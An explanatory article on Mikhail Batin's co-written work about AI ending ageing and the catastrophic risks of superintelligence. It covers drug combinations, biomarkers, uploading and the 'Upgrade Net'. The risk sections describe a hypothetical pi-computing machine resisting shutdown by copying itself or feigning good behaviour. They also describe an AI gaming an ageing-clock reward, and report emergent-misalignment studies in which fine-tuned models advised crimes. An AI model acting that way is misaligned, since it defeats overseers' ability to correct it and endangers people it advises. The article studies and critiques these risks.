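# Mikhail Batin on superintelligence: the hope of ending ageing and the risk of catastrophe

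## Who is Mikhail Batin, and what has he written about AI?

Mikhail Batin (born 1972) is a Russian activist who campaigns for radical life extension, the lengthening of human life far beyond its present limits by treating ageing itself. He founded the Science for Life Extension Foundation, a Moscow charity, and later co-founded the non-profit Open Longevity. He came to the subject from business and regional politics, not computer science. Almost everything he has published about AI is in two co-written works: a 2013 Russian book with Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophes, and a 2017 article with Turchin and three others in *Informatica*, a Slovenian computing journal. In both, Batin and his co-authors hope that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every respect, will end death from ageing, but they accept that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe.

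### From Kostroma politics to the campaign against ageing

Batin trained as a social worker and started a consulting company in 1995. In 2004 voters in Kostroma, a region north-east of Moscow, elected him to the regional parliament, where he headed the commission on social policy. He also chaired the region's federation of trade unions for several years. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, a profile and interview from about 2023 on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, he traces his interest in ageing to his social projects, some of them for gifted children. He saw that however well the projects went, everyone they helped would still become frail, fall ill and die. He began to think of ageing as an "arch-problem" behind the others, around the time he started hearing about progress in the biology of ageing.

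Batin treated ageing as a political problem from the start. In 2007 he set up a Society for Life Extension, which organised rallies and petitions and won the support of the regional government. The foundation followed in 2008, according to *Mikhail Batin*, a short biography on the same site. Around then he wrote "Лекарства от старости" ("Cures for Ageing"). He kept a blog called "Человечество+" ("Humanity+"), helped organise scientific conferences on the genetics of ageing, and in 2012 helped found a Longevity party in Moscow.

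The science he talked about in those years was biology. In Vechnaya Molodost's *For prolonging life!*, an interview he gave as the foundation's president, the journalist suggested that ageing must be natural because almost all organisms age. Batin responded to the word "almost" by pointing to species that age extremely slowly. His favourite example is the naked mole rat, a long-lived rodent.

Batin founded Open Longevity with Anastasia Egorova. He dates it to 2020, but the 2017 article already cites its website, so it must have existed in some form earlier. Open Longevity's projects include Open Genes, a database of genes linked to ageing and lifespan, and a monthly street campaign in which volunteers ask strangers how long they want to live. It also paid a laboratory in Istanbul to test combinations of four genes in flies, until the money ran out. Batin left Russia after the full-scale war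 in Ukraine began and settled in Los Angeles. He says someone will find a cure for ageing in California, but he does not know when.

Batin speaks of defeating death, while most longevity organisations prefer to speak of healthy ageing, and he doesn't mind that his language puts some donors off. He thinks that an unreasonable minority starts most social change, citing Greenpeace as an example. He also thinks that political pressure has to come before research money, as it did in Mary Lasker's American campaign against cancer. The two co-authored works stand out because these views concern voters, donors and budgets, and hardly involve AI.

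### The book of 2013 and the article of 2017

Turchin and Batin's futurology book "XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа" ("The 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe") presents the century as a choice between those two outcomes, with AI as one of the technologies that could lead to either. The book's biographical note lists Batin as director of a regenerative medicine laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Turchin joined Batin's foundation in 2010, according to Arch Mission Foundation's short biography *Alexey Turchin*, and had worked there for about three years by the time of the book.

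The article is narrower and more practical. In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) set out to find which uses of AI would add most to human lifespan at each stage of AI's development. They complain that earlier writers on benevolent AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, jump straight to superintelligence, which can solve most problems by definition. People alive now have to survive until then, so Batin and colleagues look for what AI can do for them in the meantime. They describe the article as conceptually similar to a report of the same year on military AI, which considers the same three levels of development.

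The five authors came from quite different places:

- Batin and Turchin gave the Science for Life Extension Foundation as their affiliation. In the author notes on the journal's website, Batin and Turchin appear as its president and vice president.
- Sergey Markov worked at ActiveBusinessCollection, a Moscow company. He has since moved to the centre of Russian AI: the magazine Наука и инновации, in *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), describes him as director of AI technology development at Sberbank, where he leads research on models such as GigaChat.
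- Alisa Zhila worked at IBM Watson, whose medical products are among those that the article surveys.
- David Denkenberger belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank on threats to civilisation, as well as to Tennessee State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

The article appeared in *Superintelligence* (2017), a special issue of the journal Informatica. Matjaž Gams, the journal's editor-in-chief, writes in his introduction that colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, helped him find Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had written a technical book on superintelligence, and Gams credits him with "a major boost" to the project. Nell Watson, Matthijs Maas and Ryan Carey joined him as guest editors in the following weeks. Yampolskiy and Maas both had ties to Denkenberger's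 institute, and Maas co-wrote the report on military AI to which Batin and colleagues compare their article.

The guest editors sorted the seven contributions into four that describe how superintelligence might develop and what might follow, and three that call for particular kinds of research. Batin's article is in the first group, straight after a piece by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor on how superintelligence might cause or prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The guest editors write in their summary of Batin's article that a medical superintelligence might help people to outrun ageing. Their summary gets the order wrong, because Batin and colleagues expect the much simpler AI of their own time to do this before any superintelligence exists. Most of their practical advice depends on that expectation.

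The abstract exists in two versions that differ on safety. On the journal's website, the authors "conclude" that a superintelligence based on medical AI is "intrinsically safer" than, say, military AI. In the printed article, they "suggest" that it "could be safer". The printed wording better fits the body of the article, where they concede that medical AI might also increase the danger.

### Which of the views are Batin's?

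Neither work makes clear who wrote which part, but there is good reason to suspect that Turchin wrote much of the material on risk. He is the first author of the book. Batin is the first author of the article, but the manuscript they and their colleagues posted online lists Turchin as corresponding author, the person who handles questions from editors and readers. The printed version gives an address for Turchin but not for Batin.

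The references support the same conclusion. On AI safety, Batin and colleagues say the subject is beyond their scope, make a few brief points, and refer the reader to a longer work by Turchin and Denkenberger. The earlier work of Batin's that they cite is a 2011 publication with the biologist Alexey Moskalev on biomarkers of ageing, measurable traits that predict how much longer a person will live. Batin seems more likely to have written the passages that urge readers to join patient organisations against ageing, since one of the references there is to Open Longevity. This is an inference from the men's specialities, and Denkenberger, also a specialist in catastrophic risk, could have written some of the safety passages too.

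Batin's interviews support this reading, mostly because they contain so little about AI. His clearest remark is in *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, an interview from about 2021 that first appeared in the Russian online magazine Republic. Asked when to expect a cure for old age, he allows ten years for someone to create a very large research project and ten more for its first results on human lifespan, which gives 2040 to 2045. He adds that these dates coincide with forecasts for "strong AI", here an older term for roughly human-level AI. He draws no conclusion about whether that AI would find the cure or might be dangerous, and his next sentence is about the need for a plan.

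The plan itself is about organisation and biology. Batin wants open databases, trials that patients initiate, public lobbying and a longevity counterpart to Silicon Valley. He also names nine research areas, from chronic inflammation to gene therapy, but AI is not one of them. In the 2017 article, by contrast, AI is the "main 'game changer'" that drives every other method of life extension. Batin may have changed his emphasis for a general audience, or the stronger claim may always have been more Turchin's than his.

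The later profile on Lifespan.io adds only a passing remark that Batin dreams of a "self-learning social network" that would get better and better at persuading people to want longer lives. It is unclear whether he means software or a community of activists. He seems to have published no statement of his own on AI risk between 2023 and 2026, though he also writes on Facebook, where a remark could easily go unnoticed. The book and the article are therefore better evidence of the positions Batin was willing to put his name to than of what he would say about AI if he wrote alone.

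### The vocabulary

Batin and colleagues divide AI into three levels. *Narrow AI* performs one kind of task well. For instance, reading MRI scans and recognising faces require two separately trained systems, even if both learn by the same method. Nearly all AI in 2017 was narrow.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI at about the human level across most intellectual tasks. It could hold a conversation and grasp the context of most situations. Batin and his co-authors leave aside whether it would be conscious. They assume that it could improve itself, so they follow Bostrom in expecting the era of AGI to be brief.

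Batin and colleagues expect *superintelligence* to come next. Bostrom's definition, which the guest editors use, requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Batin and colleagues also require it to surpass human civilisation as a whole. They imagine that it could govern the world, make scientific discoveries and simulate the human past in detail.

None of these definitions covers a system's goals. *Aligned AI* is AI whose goals and conduct match what people want. Turchin and Batin's book uses the older term "friendly AI". A system could in principle be superintelligent without being aligned, and most of the worry about catastrophe starts from that possibility.

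The last term, *longevity escape velocity*, comes from the study of ageing. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey uses it for the point at which life expectancy rises by at least one year per calendar year. If a person can expect to live 20 more years and medical progress adds six months of expected life each year, the remaining time shrinks by six months a year and runs out after 40 years. If progress adds a full year each year, the remaining time stops shrinking. Reaching this point does not require a complete cure for ageing, because each treatment only has to work until the next one arrives. The definition covers death from ageing and disease but, as Batin and colleagues note, not from accidents or global catastrophes.

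### Two strategies for living long enough

Batin and his co-authors wrote the article to address a disagreement between two groups who mostly share the same hopes. Some transhumanists (people who want technology to overcome the biological limits of human life) and rationalists (a loose community with a strong interest in reasoning and AI risk) believe the best investment is life extension now. Others believe the priority should be building an aligned AI, which would then solve the remaining problems, including death, and might give people something even better than immortality.

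How much the choice matters depends on when AGI arrives. Batin and colleagues consider two cases. If it arrives within two decades of 2017, most people now living could use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely, and it might make the slow search for anti-ageing drugs obsolete before that search succeeds. If it takes until the end of the century, most of them will die first, unless a huge effort with intermediate treatments keeps them alive. Batin and colleagues do not rely on the early date because AI forecasts have a poor record.

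They conclude that the two strategies do not contradict each other. Narrow AI can speed up research on ageing today, and they expect this to add several years to life expectancy, so that tens of millions of people would survive until superintelligence comes, whenever that is. They also think that an advanced AI with medical origins may be safer than one with military origins, in which case money for life extension would also support aligned AI. A person can want both, but the argument is less useful to a donor with a single budget, because a grant for ageing biomarkers helps alignment only if the claim about medical AI is true.

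## How do Batin and his co-authors expect AI to end ageing?

Batin and his co-authors expect each level of AI to counter ageing in a different way. Narrow AI would find drugs that slow ageing. AGI would look after each person's body day by day, partly from the inside. Superintelligence would replace the body or make it unnecessary. They argue for the narrow-AI stage in the most detail, and only its proposals include work that a laboratory could have started in 2017.

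### Narrow AI: drug combinations and biomarkers

Heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's disease together cause about 60 per cent of deaths in the United States, and the risk of them rises steeply with age. Batin and his co-authors argue that slowing ageing would postpone all five at once, whereas curing a rare disease would add little to average lifespan.

Some drugs, called *geroprotectors*, already slow ageing in animals. Two well-known examples are metformin, a diabetes drug, and rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system. Most of the drugs that work in mice extend lifespan by only 10 to 15 per cent, and Batin and colleagues guess that humans would gain about 5 per cent. Few researchers have tested this in humans, because a trial that measures lifespan needs a very large group and takes decades.

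Combining several drugs is a natural response to small gains. In a few mouse studies the effects multiplied, but some geroprotectors do not work together, so researchers have to test the mixtures. Since each drug is either in a mixture or out of it, ten drugs give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations (including the empty one, which can serve as a control), and 20 drugs give over a million. With two possible doses of each drug instead of one, ten drugs would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Batin and colleagues would begin with pairs, which number only 45 for ten drugs and 190 for 20. Even testing pairs was ambitious in 2017, when they reported that campaigners had failed to fund a simple test of one combination in mice.

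Batin and his colleagues hope that AI can shorten the list of mixtures to test. Their approach is based on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo used a neural network, trained on earlier games, to pick out the few moves worth considering. Batin and his colleagues propose to train a network on the properties and known effects of chemicals to pick out the few mixtures worth testing.

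The comparison with Go makes biology look easier than it is. A computer can play a game of Go quickly, and the winner is always clear. A lifespan experiment in mice, by contrast, takes years, and a network would have few past experiments on mixtures to learn from. AI could still save researchers a lot of wasted work, but only if they can score each experiment quickly.

Biomarkers are supposed to provide that score. Batin and his colleagues want a biomarker to predict mortality, to have a causal link to something that kills people, and to reverse if ageing reverses. Grey hair fails the causal test because dyeing it does not lengthen life. Blood pressure is a better candidate. They doubt that any single number can capture ageing, so they want machine learning to search for groups of measurements in large collections such as UK Biobank, which holds blood samples and health data from half a million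 people. Good biomarkers would let a trial detect slower ageing long before its participants died. Otherwise, even if AI proposed better drugs, testing them would take too long.

### AGI: a robot physician and devices in the body

Batin and his colleagues expect that with AGI everyone will have a personal robot physician. It would read data from wearable devices, adjust treatment daily, order the drugs and remind the patient to take them. They compare this to antivirus software that updates itself. They also expect "artificial scientists" to form hypotheses, run experiments in robotic laboratories and write up the results.

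Batin and his co-authors blame legal and organisational issues for the cost of clinical trials, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. They think that if robots in the home recorded how patients responded to a drug, trials could become cheaper and no longer depend on large medical companies. This could plausibly reduce paperwork and clinic visits, but it would not make drugs act faster.

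The devices would then move inside the body. The immune system already contains information about where there is inflammation and which viruses it can fight, but people cannot read this information and can change it only crudely, through vaccines. Batin and colleagues imagine a "humoral interface" that would let a computer read and change it. Tiny robots in the blood would at first monitor for disease. Later models would kill bacteria and cancer cells, and more advanced ones would continually repair the damage of ageing. Brain implants would eventually link people into a network, which Batin and colleagues also see as a safety measure.

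### Superintelligence: new bodies, uploaded minds and the return of the dead

At the last stage, a doctor or a machine would inject a single self-replicating nanorobot, a robot about the size of a cell. Within hours or weeks, its copies would replace the patient's living cells, perhaps sparing the neurons that hold personal experience. The new body would repair itself and never age. People could also choose *mind uploading*, which means copying or moving a mind from the brain to a computer, and keep backups in case of accidents. A superintelligence might even reconstruct everyone who ever lived by simulating the past in enough detail.

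For narrow AI and AGI, Batin and his colleagues can point to trends and surveys of researchers. They describe superintelligence as "by definition unpredictable" and rely instead on futurists, including Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yampolskiy, who expect it to dominate the future. Based on these futurists' views, they write that superintelligence would solve problems that once took decades "very quickly, perhaps in moments".

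This argument rests mostly on the definition of superintelligence. If superintelligence surpasses the whole of human civilisation, it can cure ageing provided that civilisation could ever have done so. The definition does not show that a cell-replacing robot is physically possible, or how long it would take to build one and make it safe. Batin and his colleagues take longer to reach superintelligence than the writers they criticise, but their last stage relies on the same reasoning.

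Their case for uploading has a similar gap. They argue that consciousness can be transferred to an ordinary computer if it is purely a matter of information, and to a specialised one if it depends on some physical basis, such as a quantum process. This assumes that engineers could reproduce the physical basis, whatever it turned out to be. It also assumes that the person would survive uploading, rather than be replaced by a replica with the same memories.

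### Surviving until the next stage

Longevity escape velocity connects the stages, because each treatment could keep people alive until the next one arrives. Better drugs might keep a woman of 70 alive until devices in her blood can repair her arteries, and the devices might keep her alive until something replaces them. Even five extra years could therefore lead to many more, but only if the next treatment arrives in that time.

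Batin and colleagues offer two backups for people who will die before AI can end ageing. *Cryonics*, their plan B, means storing a body at low temperature after death in the hope that later technology can restore the person. Three companies were storing about 250 people in 2017. Narrow AI could already help a little by using data from a wearable device to warn the company that a client is about to die. Plan C is *digital immortality*, in which a person stores DNA, video recordings, social media posts and other data that a future AI might use to build a model of them. Batin and colleagues admit that this depends on assumptions about how much information is enough and what makes someone the same person.

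Turchin (2019), in *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, develops the scheme without Batin. He compares it to the safety systems of a nuclear power plant, where each barrier takes over if the one before it fails. He also adds a plan D for much stranger hopes, such as "quantum immortality", the idea that in a large enough universe some version of a person always survives. The barriers are less independent than the comparison suggests, because he writes that every plan ultimately depends on advanced friendly AI. Cryonics and stored data therefore protect a person who dies before such AI arrives, but not if it never arrives or turns out to be unfriendly.

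### Two calculations that do not work

Batin and colleagues estimate how long people would live if they did not age. They take the lowest risk of death in the actuarial table, 0.000084 a year for American girls aged ten, and derive a life expectancy of 5,925 years, compared with 81 years with ageing. But if the yearly risk stays constant, the average lifetime is 1 divided by that risk, or about 11,900 years. The median, by which half the population would have died, is about 8,250 years. Half of the correct average is 5,952, so Batin and colleagues may have halved it by mistake and then swapped two digits. Turchin's 2019 paper repeats the figure of 5,925.

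The error changes little, since both answers are thousands of years. The choice of ten-year-old girls matters more. Turchin explains that their risk of death is low partly because parents watch over them and they do not drive or take drugs. Adults who stopped ageing would still drive. If their risk of death were 1 in 1,000 a year, they would live for 1,000 years on average. Ending ageing would still be an enormous gain, but how large depends heavily on how safely people live.

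The other calculation compares the growth of AI with the growth of mortality. Batin and colleagues write that AI's achievements in areas such as speech and image recognition double every year, while an adult's risk of death doubles every seven years. They suggest that the growth of AI could compensate for the growth in risk. On these figures, AI improves 128-fold in the time it takes the risk to double.

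The two rates measure different things. A program that becomes twice as good at recognising speech does not halve anyone's risk of a stroke. For a person's risk to stay level as they grow older, medicine would have to halve the risk at each age every seven years, or cut it by about 9.4 per cent a year. If AI doubles yearly, each doubling would have to cut patients' risk by that 9.4 per cent. Batin and colleagues give no evidence that it would. They concede that medicine adopts AI slowly and that AI's growth may level off, but they still list the comparison in their conclusion among the things they have shown.

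### Why medicine lags behind AI

Batin and colleagues recall that in 1979 a rule-based computer program could already diagnose illness better than human doctors. Nearly four decades later, most medical systems still followed rules as simple as "if the heart rate is above X, do Y".

They attribute this partly to the data. Most machine learning needs labelled examples, such as a heart recording together with the patient's diagnosis. Heart recordings are plentiful, but often nobody knows which disease the patient had, and finding out could require expensive or even harmful experiments. Methods that don't need labels performed worse at the time. Privacy is another problem, because anonymous records lose useful details, while sharing records openly may harm the people in them. Batin and colleagues hope that patient organisations will persuade their members to share data anyway.

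Other obstacles are institutional. Regulators have to approve medical AI, and hospitals, start-ups and insurers argue over who bears the risk and who pays. It is easier to put an AI on a patient's phone than in a doctor's office. Batin and colleagues acknowledge that narrow AI could take decades to move from the laboratory into effective medical practice. Such a delay would be a problem for a plan to keep people alive until the next stage, because a 70-year-old does not have decades to wait.

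### Better clocks, faster drug design

In 2017, Batin and colleagues knew of only one attempt to find biomarkers with AI, a set of neural networks trained on blood tests. Research on biomarkers has grown quickly since then. Wilczok's *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research* (2025) reviews 125 studies, many of them about "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age from biomarkers. The 2016 blood-test clock was off from people's real age by 5.5 years on average, compared with 2.8 years for a 2024 clock based on chemical marks on DNA and 1.9 years for one based on wrinkles around the eyes.

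These figures are a poor guide to whether a clock is useful in a drug trial. A clock that always gave a person's exact age in years would be useless, because it could never show that a treatment had slowed their ageing. Wrinkles have the same weakness as grey hair, because a cream that smoothed them would not lengthen anyone's life.

Drug design has also sped up. Batin and colleagues briefly mention Insilico Medicine as a start-up applying deep learning to drug discovery. The company used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to having a candidate ready for further testing. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial,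 the large test that normally comes before approval.

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. It is not a treatment for ageing as such. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Alex Zhavoronkov, who heads the company, sees ageing as the ultimate goal and the lung disease as a "gateway". He also says proving the wider effect will take many more experiments.

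### Can intelligence shorten a human trial?

Zhavoronkov told journalists that AI can take a drug from nothing to a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". His admission is more credible because he has a commercial reason to advertise AI's speed. Proffitt calls the Phase 3 trial "surprisingly traditional". In it, 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years after it identified the target. If AI doubled every year over that period, it would improve more than a thousandfold in the time taken to bring patients one new lung drug.

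Enrolment in the trial takes more than two years, and the home robots that Batin and colleagues imagine might shorten that considerably. But they could not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment without changing what the trial measures.

More drug candidates will not help much if they fail as often as before. The Rundown's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which about 40 per cent of drugs from AI-focused companies succeeded in Phase 2, close to the historical average, though the sample was small. It also reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the systems for evaluating new medicines may struggle to keep up with the supply.

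For ageing, Batin and colleagues proposed getting round this by measuring biomarkers instead of waiting for deaths. Insilico has tried this approach. *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (2026) uses six clocks to estimate biological age from the blood proteins of 42 patients in an earlier, 12-week trial of rentosertib. At week four, some of the clocks made treated patients look about 2.7 to 3.5 years younger. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Michael Levitt found the agreement between clocks from six independent groups more convincing than the size of the effect.

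That agreement is weaker than it sounds because, as The Rundown points out, a protein linked to scarring influences all six clocks. Only 21 of the 54 comparisons met the study's statistical threshold. Referees for *Nature* reviewed the paper before *Nature Biotechnology* published it. One worried that the clocks were registering only a healthier lung, and another noted that many had moved back towards their starting values by week 12. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors replied that changes in lung function explained little of the effect, but they now describe rentosertib only as a "candidate" geroprotector that needs more validation. They accept that a firm claim about ageing would require studies in people without the disease.

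Such studies would have to meet a higher standard of safety. The Next Web reports that seven of the 71 patients in the earlier trial stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. That risk may be acceptable for people who typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, but hardly for healthy people who hope to age more slowly. No regulator yet approves a drug for its effect on a protein clock. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, recommends that trials also measure outcomes such as frailty and years free of disability, which take much longer to observe than a change in blood proteins.

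## Where does catastrophic risk enter, and would a medical superintelligence be safer?

In their 2013 book, Turchin and Batin argue that nobody can live forever unless civilisation survives, so they treat ending ageing and preventing a global catastrophe as one task. A person who has stopped ageing can still die in a nuclear war or a pandemic, and an uploaded mind needs someone or something to keep its computer running.

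People who don't age also have more to lose, because they are exposed to the risk for longer. If their yearly risk of a fatal accident were 1 in 1,000, they would live 1,000 years on average. Adding a 1 in 100 yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone (an illustrative figure) would cut that to about 91 years. Batin and colleagues made the same exception in 2017, when they wrote that merging with AI would amount to practical immortality "if no global risks will happen".

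### The machine that calculates pi

AI could be one of those catastrophes. The book's example is a machine given the harmless-sounding task of calculating pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine never finishes, and more computers would always let it calculate more digits. If it were capable enough, it would have a reason, even without hating anyone, to turn more and more of the world into computers, including the things people need to live.

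Turchin and Batin also respond to two common reassurances, that people could just switch a dangerous AI off and that a sufficiently intelligent mind must be kind. The pi machine cannot calculate anything once it is off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or behaving well until nobody can stop it. The second reassurance contradicts the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The machine could understand that people want to live and still care only about digits.

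The example shows that a harmless task does not make a powerful AI safe. It is weaker as a prediction, because developers train current models on huge amounts of human writing and feedback rather than on a single instruction, and it is unclear whether such models would pursue one goal so relentlessly.

Turchin and Batin would prefer people to be integrated into one intelligence. If people were part of the superintelligence, it would have less reason to treat them as raw material. The 2017 article develops this idea and adds the claim that medicine is a good place to start.

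### Safer than military AI, or safer overall?

Batin and colleagues set AI safety aside as beyond their scope, but they write in the introduction that developing medical AI will "at least partly offset" the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

This goes further than the claim that a medical superintelligence would be safer than a military one, which could be true even if both were very dangerous. To offset the risk, medical AI would have to replace other AI or make it less dangerous. If military AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and medical AI had an independent 5 per cent chance, medical AI would be much safer, but building both would raise the total risk from 20 to 24 per cent.

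The manuscript that Batin and colleagues posted online already has the printed abstract's cautious "could be safer", so the "intrinsically safer" on the journal's web page may come from an earlier draft. They did not soften the rest of the printed article to match. In the abstract they still state as fact that medical AI's value system "is focused on human benefit", and in the introduction they say they will "demonstrate" how medical AI will lead to a beneficial superintelligence. Their section on safety has only a few brief arguments full of "if" and "may", which do not demonstrate this.

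### Would medical AI keep its makers' values?

The simplest of these arguments is that medical AI is meant to preserve lives, while military AI is generally meant to destroy them. Batin and colleagues reason that if an AI keeps its creators' values, medical AI should be less harmful.

Developers do not write their values directly into a modern AI. They reward some of its outputs during training, and it learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what they wanted, even if their values are excellent. Suppose a company wants to slow ageing and rewards an AI for finding drugs that lower people's scores on an ageing clock. The AI could learn to look for anything that lowers the score, including drugs that change the proteins the clock measures without slowing ageing.

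Even a correctly learned goal could be the wrong one. An AI whose only goal was to prevent deaths might ban driving, or keep everyone sedated in a safe room. Doctors weigh survival against comfort, freedom and the patient's wishes, and a medical superintelligence would have to do the same.

Batin and colleagues add that medical AI may be safer if the orthogonality thesis "has some exceptions". This seems to be the wrong condition. If almost any goal can go with great intelligence, so can a sincere wish to help patients, and a safe medical superintelligence is possible without exceptions. But nobody can rely on intelligence to produce that wish. The argument therefore depends on a reliable way to give an AI the intended goal and preserve it while the AI improves itself. An exception would help only if skill in medicine somehow brought a doctor's values with it.

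### Models trained on bad medical advice

Experiments on chatbots give some idea of how far a focus on medicine makes a model safer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. They trained separate models on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.

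Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Training on the sets of correct answers did not have this effect.

Ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so part of the health model's score may have come from giving more bad health advice. However, wrong advice in the other fields caused a similar degree of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) removes the overlap by testing each model eight times on 168 questions outside its training subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers in 360 of 1,344 cases (26.8 per cent), compared with 34.5 per cent for a model trained on finance and 27.3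 per cent for one trained on sports. The medical subject therefore gave little or no protection against the misalignment caused by training on wrong advice.

Nobody would knowingly train a medical superintelligence on bad advice, and other results are more encouraging for Batin and colleagues. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat conversations. Five of them, including both trained on medical advice, showed negligible misalignment, while one trained on risky financial advice showed 18 per cent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to repair a model they had misaligned by training it on insecure code.

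These results suggest that developers can often prevent or repair the problem, but not that medicine is safer than other fields. Correct advice about law or cars also left GPT-4o aligned. Alignment depended on whether the answers were right, which can be hard to check in medicine. Batin and colleagues cite a study in which second opinions differed from the original diagnosis in 88 per cent of cases, though they note that doctors probably sought second opinions mostly in uncertain cases.

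### A network of augmented people

Batin and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence made up partly of humans would avoid the problem of giving a machine human values. They call this system the "Upgrade Net". It would begin with patient organisations that work like social networks, where members share information, pay for research and take part in trials. Brain implants would later connect the members directly. An AI "firewall" would control what each person shared, and an AI "dispatcher" would keep track of members' conversations. Eventually each person would have an AGI assistant that worked like an extra layer of the brain, and human minds would merge with computer superintelligence.

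Batin and colleagues think the network should be "relatively safer than other routes to AI" because its values would come from its members. It would at least start with some concern for people, which the pi machine lacks. But people with ordinary human values have fought wars and run dictatorships, and the members would still have to decide whose values prevail when they disagree.

The implants could also change those values. Batin and colleagues suggest that even a simple implant could prevent road rage and suicide by controlling emotions. Anyone who controlled a more advanced version could change what the members wanted, and the network would then follow its members' values only formally. A similar problem arises if the AI assistants do most of the thinking, because the human members might approve decisions they no longer understood.

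The main advantage of this route is that people could take it gradually. They could try a simple implant, see what went wrong and refuse the next one, whereas it might be impossible to correct a finished superintelligence. Batin and colleagues also expect members to keep as much autonomy as they like over their memory, consciousness and skills. Gradual adoption would work best if nobody were in a hurry. If groups that gave more control to AI became much more powerful than the rest, cautious members would have to do the same or lose influence.

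### Uploads and runaway self-improvement

Uploading people's minds would take the merger further. Batin and colleagues expect uploads to have human values from the start. They also think an AI based on uploads would be less likely to improve itself quickly and without limit, because its structure would be complex and opaque. An upload that wanted to become more intelligent would not know which of its many connections to change.

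This might slow down a deliberate redesign, but an upload could become more powerful in easier ways, such as running on faster computers or making a thousand copies of itself and dividing the work among them. Today's neural networks are also largely opaque, yet developers produce better ones by changing the size of the network, the data or the training.

Opacity also makes a mind harder to check. Wang and colleagues could partly interpret GPT-4o's internal activity, and they found patterns linked to misaligned behaviour, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Similar methods might one day reveal whether an upload was still well disposed towards people. But a mind that others could read and adjust so precisely would also be easier to improve, so uploads could not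 easily have both the safety of being easy to check and the safety of being hard to improve.

Batin and colleagues also warn that medical AI could lead to *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows features of the brain's design without copying any particular person. They cite Bostrom for the view that such AI is dangerous. It could have much of the brain's ability without the values that make an uploaded person seem safe. Elsewhere in the article, they describe how tiny medical robots might map the brain's structure and so help to bring about AGI. Neuromorphic AI might well arrive before uploads, because an upload would require a complete copy of someone's mind, while an engineer could learn useful tricks from an incomplete map.

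### A network that polices other AI

Only one of Batin and colleagues' arguments really explains how medical AI might offset the risk from other AI. They imagine that the Upgrade Net could act as a "global police force". It would look for signs of terrorism, prevent dangerous AI systems from appearing, and be so capable that nobody would need to build them.

The timing is a problem because the network would have to be in place before anyone built a dangerous superintelligence. It depends on safe brain implants, which would need human trials, while a company can develop an ordinary AI without surgery. The network would need enough power to stop every rival, so a fault in its own values would also be catastrophic. People would need to know the network was safe before they let it police rivals, so they could not rely on its policing record as evidence.

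It is also unclear how the police would work with the firewall. If members could keep their thoughts private, so could a terrorist. If the network could inspect everyone's thoughts, its surveillance would be more thorough than any that exists now. People who refused implants would be outside the network, which would have to monitor them by other means.

Batin and colleagues concede that medical AI might be less controlled than military AI and could undergo explosive self-improvement. This concession is more serious because they want home robots to make clinical trials independent of large medical companies, and they expect medical AI to move into phones, homes and eventually bodies. An army can keep a weapon on a closed network with a few authorised users. It would be much harder to recall a faulty medical AI from millions of homes, and harder still to remove it from the bodies of patients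 who depended on it.

### The same model in the clinic and elsewhere

The comparison between medical and military AI assumes that they are separate systems, so that a superintelligence could grow out of one or the other. This was a natural assumption in 2017, when most AI was narrow, but today's leading models are general-purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model underlying both products, which has designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics, and which Anthropic also offers for biomedical research.

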